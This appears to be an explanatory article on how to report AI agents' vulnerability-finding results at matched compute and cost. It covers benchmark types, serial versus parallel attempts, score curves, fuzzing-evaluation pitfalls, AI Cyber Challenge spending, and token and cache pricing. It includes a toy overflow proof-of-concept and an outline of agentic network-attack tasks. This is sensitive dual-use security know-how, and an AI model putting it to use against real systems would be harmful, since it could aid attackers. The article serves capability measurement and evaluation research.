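# Compute- and Cost-Matched Reporting of AI Vulnerability-Finding Results

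## What a vulnerability-finding score measures

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read data it should protect, or run commands on the machine. People have long searched for these flaws by hand and with automated tools, chiefly fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands on a computer and act on the results, now do this work too. Companies, universities and government institutes publish scores for these agents, and readers use the scores to compare models and to judge what attackers and defenders could achieve with them. The scores depend heavily on how much computing each agent was allowed to use. Compute- and cost-matched reporting means comparing agents at equal computing effort or equal cost, or at least publishing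 results in a form that lets others make that comparison.

### How an agent looks for a vulnerability

*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes vulnerability discovery as a composite ability in which an agent has to understand source code, work out what inputs the program will accept, build and run them, and correct itself from the results. A toy program from *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) shows how these parts fit together. The program accepts a message whose first byte sets a mode, whose second byte gives a length, and whose remaining bytes are the payload. Before copying the payload into an eight-byte space, it checks that the message contains as many payload bytes as the length byte specifies, but it never checks that they will fit.

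An agent that reads only the first part of this code may think the length check is adequate. Once it has read both parts, it can hypothesize that a nine-byte payload will overrun the space. The smallest test is an eleven-byte message with mode 1, length 9 and any nine bytes. If the agent gets the mode wrong or sends too few bytes, the program rejects the message before reaching the flaw, with no visible effect, and the agent has to find out why and try again. An input that does trigger the flaw is a proof of concept. Real projects have thousands of files, so this cycle takes longer. Lu and Chen recorded 200 runs on real projects, which used 32,924 model calls, or about 165 per run.

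The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software around it, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two interact as a loop. At step *t*, the model receives the memory *m*<sub>t</sub> and returns a response containing an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, typically a shell command. The scaffold executes the action in the test environment, collects an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, and writes the response and observation into the memory *m*<sub>t+1</sub> for the next step. The *Cybench* scaffold kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, so the model could not see older ones. An attempt is the whole sequence of steps on one task, from a fresh start until the model succeeds, gives up or is cut off. Other papers call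 this a run, sample or trajectory.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and providers bill by it. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. When a long attempt outgrows the window, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the attempt with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compacted whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. This let single attempts run to millions of tokens. Reasoning effort is a separate setting that governs how much a model thinks before it answers or acts in each call. In the same study's main experiment, a call could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, regardless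 of how much of the attempt's total allowance remained.

The budget is a limit, fixed in advance, on the tokens, dollars, turns or time an agent may use. The spend is what the agent actually used. Writers easily confuse the two because the budget is the number they have to hand. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in business software's rules about who may do what, allows 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. A full sweep of 1,584 attempts would therefore cost at most $7,920, but the actual bill may be well below that. It also matters which limit an agent reaches first. In a follow-up experiment with larger allowances, one agent used 238 turns and $13.18, then ran out of time without submitting anything.

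### Four kinds of task

A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle in which the solver must retrieve a secret string, the flag, hidden behind one or more deliberate flaws. *Cybench* consists of 40 such puzzles taken from four competitions. One of them is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The source files reveal the user name and password, and a careless comparison in the code lets an attacker bypass the one-time passwords. The files on the agent's machine contain a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the server. Grading only requires comparing two strings, so there is almost no room for dispute about whether the agent succeeded. But the puzzle omits much of the real job, because the agent knows that a solvable flaw exists. AISI also points out that even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation.

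*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known bugs in real software. It uses 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's fuzzing service and since repaired by developers. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, and must build an input that triggers it. The evaluators compile the program with sanitizers, runtime checks that stop it with an error report when, for instance, it writes outside the memory allocated to it. An input counts if it crashes the old version and, to tie the crash to the particular flaw, does not crash the repaired one.

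Evaluators do not always require that condition. Lu and Chen gave their agents a starting point in the code but no description of the flaw. They counted any crash of the old version as a success and separately reported how often the input crashed the old version but not the repaired one. One agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 80% under the looser rule and 50% under the stricter one on the same ten runs. Flaws that cause no crash need a custom test. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, includes a web platform on which one user could delete another user's project. The test checks the database to confirm that the project is gone, and the same attack must fail once the missing permission check is added.

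When real code is searched for unknown bugs, nobody knows how many it contains, so the result is a count of findings rather than a percentage of bugs found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs such a search. Anthropic starts many copies of an agent in isolated containers, each with the project's code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. For memory errors, a sanitizer crash confirms the bug. Another agent then checks whether each report is real and interesting, and professional reviewers examine the most severe ones before anyone writes to the maintainers.

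A report becomes a validated finding when it passes a stated test, but these tests vary greatly in strength. A reproducible crash is good evidence that a bug exists but little evidence of how serious it is, and one model's approval of another's report is weaker evidence of both. Human review is slow, and no person had yet checked most of the bugs attributed to Claude Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

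In a multi-step network attack, the agent works its way through a simulated network of many machines. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, with sensitive data in a protected internal database as the goal. The agent has to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines, so finding a vulnerability is only one part of the task. Evaluators report either the share of attempts that reached the end or the average number of steps completed. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, since an average of 16 steps could mean that every attempt stopped halfway or that half of them finished and the rest completed no steps.

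None of these four measures can be converted into another. This is a problem because much of the careful work on spending uses puzzles and simulated networks, while the people who ask about vulnerability-finding mostly want to know about unknown bugs in real code.

### Model, scaffold and spend together

A vulnerability-finding score measures a model working with a particular scaffold under particular limits, though headlines tend to attach the score to the model alone. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which follows agents from discovering a flaw through to repairing it, lists success rates for each pairing of model and scaffold, with every run limited to $10 and 90 minutes. With another scaffold, the same model may have a very different score and cost, and with a larger budget, the same pairing will often solve more tasks. Readers can therefore attribute a difference between two scores to the model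 only if the scaffold, spending, tasks and rule for success were the same.

A useful description of a set-up can be brief. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers a joint exercise by several national AI institutes, reports ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the two tools available, a command line and Python. With these details, a reader can at least tell whether another result came from similar conditions.

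### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use additional compute in two ways, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls serial and parallel. Two evaluators with the same total spend may have chosen differently. Serial use puts everything into one long attempt, which gives the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and build on earlier discoveries. Parallel use divides the same total among several shorter attempts, each starting fresh, in the hope that one succeeds.

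The choice comes down to how quickly an attempt's chances fall as its budget shrinks. Write *p*(*b*) for the probability that one attempt with budget *b* solves a given task. A single attempt with the whole budget *B* succeeds with probability *p*(*B*). If *k* independent attempts share the budget equally, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*(*B*/*k*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose one full-length attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If a quarter-length attempt succeeds 15% of the time, four of them give a 48% chance of at least one success, so splitting is better. If a quarter-length attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, four of them give a 19% chance, so one full-length attempt is better. The formula applies to one task at a time. An evaluator who applies it to a benchmark's average success rate will overstate the gain, because extra attempts don't help on tasks the agent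 can never solve.

Some tasks require a minimum token budget per attempt, and splitting a total budget into attempts smaller than that is useless. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all fail, even though their total budget is the same as that of one 100-million-token attempt.

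McFadyen and colleagues compared the two uses systematically on five benchmarks. At the largest total budget, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on average in every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The gains were large on question-answering tasks but small on the three benchmarks where an agent works with tools in a persistent environment. On those three, the ten short attempts overtook the single long one only as the total budget neared its maximum. Bug-hunting looks more like those three, which is a reason to expect depth to matter there, but the study did not run this comparison on its security tasks.

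Parallel attempts also require a person or program to recognise which one succeeded. This takes almost no effort when success produces a flag or a crash, but in an open-ended search each additional attempt may produce another report for a person to check. Parallel attempts have an advantage in such a search, however, because they can find many different bugs. Carlini and colleagues point each copy of their agent at a different file, which makes it less likely that hundreds of copies will find the same bug.

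### Two questions a reader may have

Readers usually want to know either whether a result can be achieved at all or how much it costs. A government considering a well-funded attacker needs to know whether it can be achieved. The cost matters to a maintainer with a few hundred dollars for a security review, and to anyone estimating how many attackers could afford the same attack. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish results at high budgets, which bear on what well-resourced actors could achieve, from results at low budgets, which bear on how accessible a capability is.

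Suppose an agent solved 40% of the tasks in an evaluation. Some of the failed attempts may have run out of budget on tasks the agent would have solved with more. If the success rate was still climbing when the evaluators stopped, 40% is a lower bound on what the agent can solve. The score also doesn't show how much was spent. The same 40% might have cost $2 a task or $200, and a stated cap gives only the upper limit.

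METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several single numbers that an evaluator could report instead. The score at the practical plateau, where further spending adds little, helps answer the first question, if a plateau exists. The spending needed to reach a fixed score helps answer the second. A score at fixed spending shows how systems rank only at that level of spending.

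A dollar figure can also mislead if it covers only the successful run. The Anthropic search found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. That was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues note that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

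## Choosing what to hold equal

Two evaluators can match their comparisons carefully and still disagree because they held different things equal. The things that must be equal depend on the claim. To show that one model finds vulnerabilities better than another, an evaluator has to keep everything except the model the same, including the tools and the starting information.

In a comparison of whole systems, each system uses its own scaffold, because the scaffold is part of what the comparison tests. The tasks, the rule for success and the total resources must still be equal. That total must include everything the system uses, such as model calls, rented machines, a fuzzer running alongside the model, and any analysis it does before the timed run.

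For a claim about price, the evaluator holds the result equal and compares how much each agent spent to reach it. The result might be solving 60% of a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed test for what counts as solved. Both totals should use prices from the same date.

### The score curve

The function *s*(*x*) gives the score an agent reaches when it uses *x* dollars, tokens or hours. On a benchmark, the score is usually the share of tasks solved. The amount an agent needs to reach a target score is the smallest *x* at which *s*(*x*) reaches that target. If *s*(*x*) never gets that high, no finite amount is enough.

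Take two invented models, tested at three levels of spending per task.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 10% |
| $10 | 45% | 45% |
| $100 | 50% | 75% |

Most published results give the score at a fixed expenditure, which is one row of this table. A leads by 20 percentage points at $1, the models tie at $10, and B leads by 25 points at $100. Each row is accurate, but each gives a different ranking. A single row is a safe basis for comparison if both curves have flattened by that level of spending, but it misleads if the curves cross or are still climbing. Evaluators sometimes choose a low limit deliberately, because a generous one would push every model close to 100% and hide the differences between them. This is a reasonable way to separate models, but the resulting ranking applies only to low-cost attempts.

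A buyer who needs a certain score can compare what A and B cost to reach it. Prices between the tested spending levels can be estimated by drawing straight lines between neighbouring results on a chart with a logarithmic spending axis. At 30%, A costs $1 per task and B costs about $3.70, nearly four times as much. At 45%, both cost $10. At 70%, B costs about $68, while A did not reach that score within the tested range and never will if its curve has levelled off near 50%. Extending A's last gain of 5 points per tenfold increase in spending would give a price of $1 million per task, but three measurements are too few to justify publishing that figure.

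Results on an easy target therefore don't show what an agent cannot do. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains between model generations came mainly from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from greater efficiency. A single price ratio can't capture those gains, though it would be enough if the newer model were simply cheaper by the same ratio at every target.

The score at a plateau is the score at the point where further spending adds little. To use it, an evaluator needs a rule for "little", and different rules can give different results. If the rule is a gain of no more than 5 points from a tenfold increase in spending, A has a plateau at about 50% and B has none, since its last tenfold increase added 30 points. But a rule stated in points per dollar gives B a plateau too, because B gained almost 4 points per extra dollar between $1 and $10 and only a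 third of a point per extra dollar after that. The score may also rise again after a flat stretch if an agent has to understand a large program before it can find anything in it.

Returns to expenditure measure how much the score rises as spending increases. If the score follows *s*(*x*) = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *x*, where *x* is spending, each tenfold increase adds *b* points. A gains 15 points and then 5, while B gains 35 and then 30, so B's returns look almost steady. Returns can also be expressed as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the score rises for each 1% of extra spending. B's elasticity falls from 0.65 to 0.22, which looks like a steep decline even though it is calculated from the same three scores. Neither measure shows how high the score is, and a strong model near 100% will always show poor returns because it has little left to gain. Extrapolation is also risky,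 since another tenfold increase at B's last rate would take its score to 105%.

An evaluator who knows what a solved task is worth can combine score and spending into one number. If a solved task is worth *V* dollars, the net value per task is *V* × *s*(*x*) − *x*. At *V* = $20, the best choice in the table is A at $1, with a net value of $5. At *V* = $500, it is B at $100, with a net value of $275. Which model is better therefore depends on how much a finding is worth, and that differs greatly between a hobby project and a bank.

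Evaluators can draw a similar curve for human experts and find the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person paid the same amount. There is no such maximum once the agent wins at every budget, but evaluators can still calculate the ratio of the agent's cost to the person's cost for a fixed score.

### Tokens, dollars, turns, hours

The curve also depends on what *x* stands for.

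| Axis | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One model against another in the same scaffold | Models split text differently, and a large model does more computing per token than a small one |
| Dollars | Price, and whole systems that combine models with rented machines | Prices change, and buyers get different discounts |
| Turns | How well an agent uses its steps, or how often it must touch a guarded target | One turn may be a short command or the start of a long fuzzing run |
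| Wall-clock time | Work to a deadline, such as a review before a release | It varies with the provider's speed and with the number of parallel copies |
| GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) | Physical computing, for people who run models on their own machines | Outsiders can't observe it for most commercial models, and processors differ |

Token count is the natural first choice for a claim about models because it doesn't change when a provider cuts prices. It is a poor measure for a system that does much of its work outside the model. Only dollars can combine that work and model use into one total, although converting tokens into dollars has its own difficulties. Equal wall-clock time is a weak match unless the evaluator also fixes how many agents may run at once, since ten agents working for an hour use ten times as many agent-hours as one.

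When an evaluation sets several limits at once, the agents are matched only on the limit that stops them. If a slow agent runs out of time after spending $3 and a fast one spends the full $10, the two are not matched on cost, even though both had a $10 limit.

### What fuzzing researchers learned

Fuzzing researchers met these problems years before researchers working on AI agents did. A fuzzer can run for any length of time, and because it changes its inputs at random, two runs of the same fuzzer can produce very different results. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers. Running times ranged from an hour to weeks, mostly without justification, and 17 of the papers didn't report how many times the experiment was repeated.

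"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, a modified version of it, generally in 30 or more trials of 24 hours each. On nm, a small utility that lists the names inside a compiled program, the median number of crashing inputs over 30 runs was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800, so someone who ran each fuzzer only once might have preferred AFL.

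The ranking also changed with time, as it did for the invented models A and B. On nm, starting from three sample files, AFLFast had found a median of 4 crashing inputs after six hours, and no AFL run had found any. After 24 hours, AFL's median was 14 and AFLFast's was 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so more repetitions at six hours would only have made the researchers more confident in a ranking that later reversed. On another program, gif2png, AFL's median stayed at zero for 13 hours and then reached about 40 within seven more, so a plateau rule applied at hour 13 would have recorded a score of zero.

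Klees and colleagues recommended runs of at least 24 hours, repeated trials with a statistical test, and plots of performance over time, which show the result at any shorter time limit. They also considered summarizing each plot by the area under its curve. This favors early finds, but it may rank a fuzzer that finds five crashes steadily above one that finds ten at the last moment. The starting files mattered as much as the time limit. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that began with an empty file. When both fuzzers began with one valid file, the medians were 24 and 23 crashing inputs. Counts of crashing inputs greatly overstate the number of bugs. On another program, nine fixes accounted for 57,142 supposedly unique crashes.

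Later studies followed the advice on running time better than the advice on repetition. None of the fuzzing studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) used the 30 trials that Klees and colleagues had used. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. They found that 56% included a 24-hour experiment, but 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment and 63% ran no statistical test.

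They judged that 74% of the papers had allocated computing resources fairly, and for another 15% they couldn't tell. Eight papers had not, and evaluations of AI agents can fail in the same ways. Four started the clock only after the new fuzzer had finished preparing, and an agent that indexes a whole codebase before its budget starts gets the same advantage. Two used different numbers of processor cores, in one case giving the new fuzzer twice as many. One equalised the number of program executions instead of the running time, which favours a slow tool. The eighth gave the extra resources to the older method.

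Schloegel and colleagues also re-examined EcoFuzz, a fuzzer that was well ahead of its rivals when its designers plotted the number of program paths found against the number of executions. EcoFuzz did worse when they measured branches of code covered over time on three of the same targets. It trailed its rivals in every comparison except one, where the difference was not significant. Because both the score and the axis had changed, we can't tell which change made EcoFuzz look worse.

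### Equal budgets, unequal spending

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, each of the seven teams had the same budget of $85,000 for machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and $50,000 for model calls. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, most of them containing planted flaws, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the contest, lists what each team spent. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, had already calculated spending per point.

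| Team | Models | Machines | Total | Final score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | 210.7 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | 105.0 | $379 |
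| Lacrosse | $600 | $7,100 | $7,800 | 9.6 | about $810 |

(The Lacrosse figure is recalculated from the survey's total. Trail of Bits had $751, from a total smaller than the sum of its parts.)

Although the teams had equal budgets, the highest spender used 13 times as much as the lowest. The gap was partly due to design. Team Atlanta scaled its machines to the cloud allowance for each challenge to use all of it, while 42-b3yond-6ug relied on conventional fuzzing and gave models a minor role. Breakdowns also contributed to the gap. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of activity from Trail of Bits after the third of the contest's seven phases, or from Theori after the fourth, and Lacrosse crashed when it ran out of resources.

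An equal budget is still a fair basis for deciding which system achieves most when allowed up to $135,000, because a system that stops early has failed at part of the job. However, it is a poor basis for claims about price. Trail of Bits presents its $181 per point as remarkable efficiency, but the total cost was low partly because the system had stopped working. Had it kept running, both its spending and its points would probably have risen, and the resulting cost per point is unknown. An evaluator who wants equal spending has to compare what the agents actually used, and should publish that figure beside the budget in any case.

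The same table shows how much the choice of axis matters. Teams earned points for repairs and reports as well as discovery. On discovery alone, 42-b3yond-6ug ranked second, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. Counting only model spending, 42-b3yond-6ug paid about $16 per discovery point and Team Atlanta paid $369, 23 times as much. With machines included, they paid $568 and $1,298, a little over a twofold difference. These figures aren't true prices of discovery, because the money also paid for repairs, but counting only tokens would leave out nearly all of 42-b3yond-6ug's spending.

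DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says the technology had advanced significantly since the semifinal a year earlier, with the share of planted flaws found rising from 37% to 86%. But the systems also had more time and money in the final. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), semifinal systems had four hours and $100 of model calls per challenge. In the final they had six or twelve hours, and the model budget averaged about $940 per challenge. The tasks had changed too, so the two percentages can't show how much of the gain came from better systems.

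DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task, which is easy to mistake for the cost of finding a vulnerability. Carney's award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define it as the cost of one successful proof, repair, report assessment or bundle of these, and put total spending at $359,000. Together, these figures imply about 2,360 successes. The survey lists only about 590 distinct submissions from all teams, including incorrect ones, so the average may well count duplicates. Dividing the same $359,000 by the 54 distinct planted flaws that the teams found gives about $6,650 each. This overstates the cost of each discovery, because the total also covers repairs, previously unknown flaws and the overlapping work of seven teams. Neither figure includes development, for which each finalist had received $2 million and further model credits.

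## Counting tokens and dollars

Companies that sell access to language models charge for each call, and an agent makes a new call at every turn. Each call usually includes the whole record of the attempt so far, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Most of the bill is therefore for text the model has already processed.

### What a call costs

Providers store the results of that earlier processing in a cache for a short time, and charge much less for text they find there. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides the cost of a call into four parts:

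*C* = *p*<sub>r</sub>*R* + *p*<sub>w</sub>*W* + *p*<sub>u</sub>*U* + *p*<sub>o</sub>*O*

*R* is the number of input tokens read from the cache, *W* the number written to it for later calls, *U* the number of other input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the price of one token of the corresponding kind. The model bill for an attempt is the sum of *C* over all its calls.

In a hypothetical attempt of 100 turns, the record grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, so the model reads 2,000*k* tokens at turn *k*. It writes 500 tokens each turn. The record's growth rate is realistic, as it typically grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Over the whole attempt, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens, of which only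 0.2 million are new.

Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table shows the attempt's cost at those rates, calculated in three ways.

| | Tokens | No caching | Cached input at 10% of the input price | Opus 5.5's actual cache prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 9.9 million | $39.60 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
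| New input | 0.2 million | $0.80 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Output | 0.05 million | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | | $41.40 | $5.76 | $3.98 |

The last column is lower because Anthropic charges 5% of the input price for cached text on this model, against 10% on most of its others. The figure in that column also includes the charge for writing to the cache, which is 25% above the ordinary input price. An evaluator who priced all 10.1 million tokens at $4 per million would overstate the bill tenfold. Two models with the same headline prices can also cost different amounts to run. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at the same $4 and $20 but charges 10% of the input price for cached text, so the same token counts would cost $5.76 before any charge for cache writes.

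The saving disappears if the cache expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and compiling a large project or running a fuzzer can easily take longer. If the cache expired just before turn 100, the provider would have to process and store 198,000 old tokens again, which would cost 99 cents instead of 4 and raise the attempt's bill by almost 25%. A one-hour cache would add 60 cents to the whole attempt, so it is cheaper if even one late expiry is likely. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the cache supplied 95.7% of the input, but providers still had to reprocess 3.8 times as much text after misses as there was new input. Most misses followed a pause while a person read or typed. An unattended search for bugs has no such pauses, so it may have fewer misses as long as its commands are short.

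Output has the highest price per token but is often a small part of the total cost. At list prices, cached input made up 59.5% of the cost of those sessions, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that cached input was the largest cost at every stage when Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed reported bugs in open-source projects. Both studies cover ordinary programming. Hunting for vulnerabilities involves a similar cycle of reading files and running commands, but the proportions may differ.

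Many models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before answering. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, API customers can't see these tokens but still pay for them. In the Codex sessions, reasoning made up 41% of all output tokens. If the model in the invented attempt used 2,000 hidden tokens per turn on top of its 500 visible ones, output would cost $5 instead of $1, and the total bill would double to $7.98.

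Evaluators should take token counts from the provider's usage records rather than from the visible transcript. Even those records can be incomplete. Claude Code's logs include reasoning in the output total without giving a separate figure. A user of Groq, which hosts open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), described a worse case in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*. The service returned reasoning text but always gave the number of reasoning tokens as zero. It still reported the output total, so the user could calculate the bill but not how much of it was for reasoning.

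The reasoning-effort setting should appear beside the price, because it affects how many of these tokens a model produces. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats each combination of model and setting as a separate product, and points out that leaving the setting blank means different things for different models. Running two models at "default effort" therefore does not put them under matched conditions.

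### The rest of the bill

The main agent's calls are the easiest part to count because they are all in one log. Many scaffolds also call auxiliary models to summarise old text, explore part of the code or judge whether a reported bug is real. In Lu and Chen's study, such calls cancelled out savings made elsewhere. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which examines ways of shortening an agent's record, includes the summariser in its estimate of input cost:

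input cost = *N*<sub>fresh</sub> + 0.1 *N*<sub>cached</sub> + *N*<sub>summary</sub>

The unit of cost is the price of one fresh input token. All of the summariser's input counts at the full rate, while the agent's cached input counts at a tenth of that rate.

Compaction can therefore save far more tokens than dollars. Suppose the scaffold in the 100-turn attempt replaces its 100,000-token record with a 5,000-token summary after turn 50. Total input, including the summariser's, falls 46%, from 10.1 million tokens to 5.45 million. At Opus 5.5's prices, the bill falls only 11%, from $3.98 to about $3.55, because nearly all the tokens saved were cheap cached tokens and the summariser's work is charged at full price.

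Some tools are billed separately. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and 8 cents an hour to host a running agent session. Running code on its machines costs 5 cents per container-hour after a customer's first 1,550 hours each month, which are free. These charges are small compared with the model bill for a typical attempt, but the cost of the evaluator's own machines, including the servers that agents attack, may not be. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, machines accounted for 78% of the seven teams' total spending.

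Failed attempts belong in the total too, and they often cost more than successful ones. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, describes a simulated attack that involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw. The average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost only $7.15. A successful run stops at the goal, while a failing one may continue until it reaches its limit, which was 1,000 iterations here. Bai and colleagues found that models repairing bugs also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model.

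Attempts that end because a container crashed or the provider returned an error are harder to classify. An evaluator may reasonably rerun them and leave them out of the success rate, but their tokens still cost money. That spending is best listed separately, since a more reliable set-up would avoid it.

The items easiest to leave out are those missing from the main agent's log: auxiliary calls, machines, preparation and discarded runs. Published results often include no cost figures at all. Irregular notes that the documents AI companies publish with new models usually give success rates with little or no analysis of cost, although Anthropic did publish average costs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *CyberGym*. The time people spend checking reports is also a cost and should appear on a separate line, in hours.

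### Why equal token counts are not equal effort

The same text can take a different number of tokens on different models. Anthropic's description of its text-editing tool takes 745 tokens on Claude 4.6 and earlier models and 974 on Claude 4.7 and later ones (31% more). The description of its command-line tool goes from 244 tokens to 325 (33% more). If token counts for program code rose by a similar amount, a newer model with a limit of 10 million tokens could read about a quarter less code than an older one. The ratio for code may differ from the ratio for these two short descriptions, but an evaluator can measure it by counting the tokens in the same source files for each model.

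The amount of computing per token also varies between models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. A model that used 80 billion would need roughly twice as much arithmetic per token. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use to do the same job. Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same scaffold and the same 500 bug-repair tasks, with four runs per task. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the tasks that all eight solved, so the gap was not due to some models attempting harder problems. The less efficient models viewed and edited files more often, and about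 half of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

These differences can outweigh the list price. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use, by a factor of up to 28. A revision two months later, with twelve kinds of task, raised the share to 32%. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more in total. Most of these tasks were in mathematics, science and programming, so the size of the effect in vulnerability work is unknown. An older comparison, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which could cancel much of their price advantage. The models it tested are no longer current,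 so the ratio may have changed.

Newer models may also be more economical, but the evidence for this comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI claims it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Astra costs five times as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, at $10 against $2 for input and $50 against $10 for output. With the same mix of input and output tokens, an attempt with Astra would cost less only if it used less than a fifth as many tokens as Sol.

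Even for one model, a single measurement is weak evidence of what a task costs. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that total tokens sometimes differed by a factor of 30. When they asked the models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions were usually too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best), so an evaluator can't substitute an estimate for a measured count.

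### Why dollar figures need a date

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the average price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. At that average, a $10 limit would now buy more than ten times as many tokens as in 2023. But a lower price per token doesn't imply a lower bill per attempt. Fortune also reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, which economist Torsten Slok attributed to companies running more agents as tokens became cheaper.

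The average also hides large differences between types of model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks how much more sellers charged per token for reasoning models than for other models. Within two quarters, the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to about half, after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap competitor. An evaluator therefore can't update an old result by applying one rate of decline.

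Recalculating costs from the original token counts is better. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model in the same line as Opus 5.5, the 100-turn attempt costs $22.35. At Opus 5.5's prices, the same tokens cost $3.98, less than a fifth as much. A reader who saw only the two totals might mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent's skill.

A model's price can change within months. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 for input and $10 for output and announced that these prices would rise to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026, but later cancelled the increase. Someone who budgeted for an autumn evaluation at the higher prices would have overestimated its cost by 50%. OpenAI calls the price of GPT-5.6 Sol promotional and promises it only until 21 November 2026.

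The date alone doesn't settle the price, because sellers charge different rates on the same day.

- Anthropic and OpenAI halve the price of work submitted in batches for later processing. This suits single questions better than agents, which need each answer before they can take the next step.
- Both companies charge double for faster service on their leading models.
- Anthropic adds 10% on recent models if a customer requires processing in the United States. Large customers may also negotiate discounts that nobody else can see.
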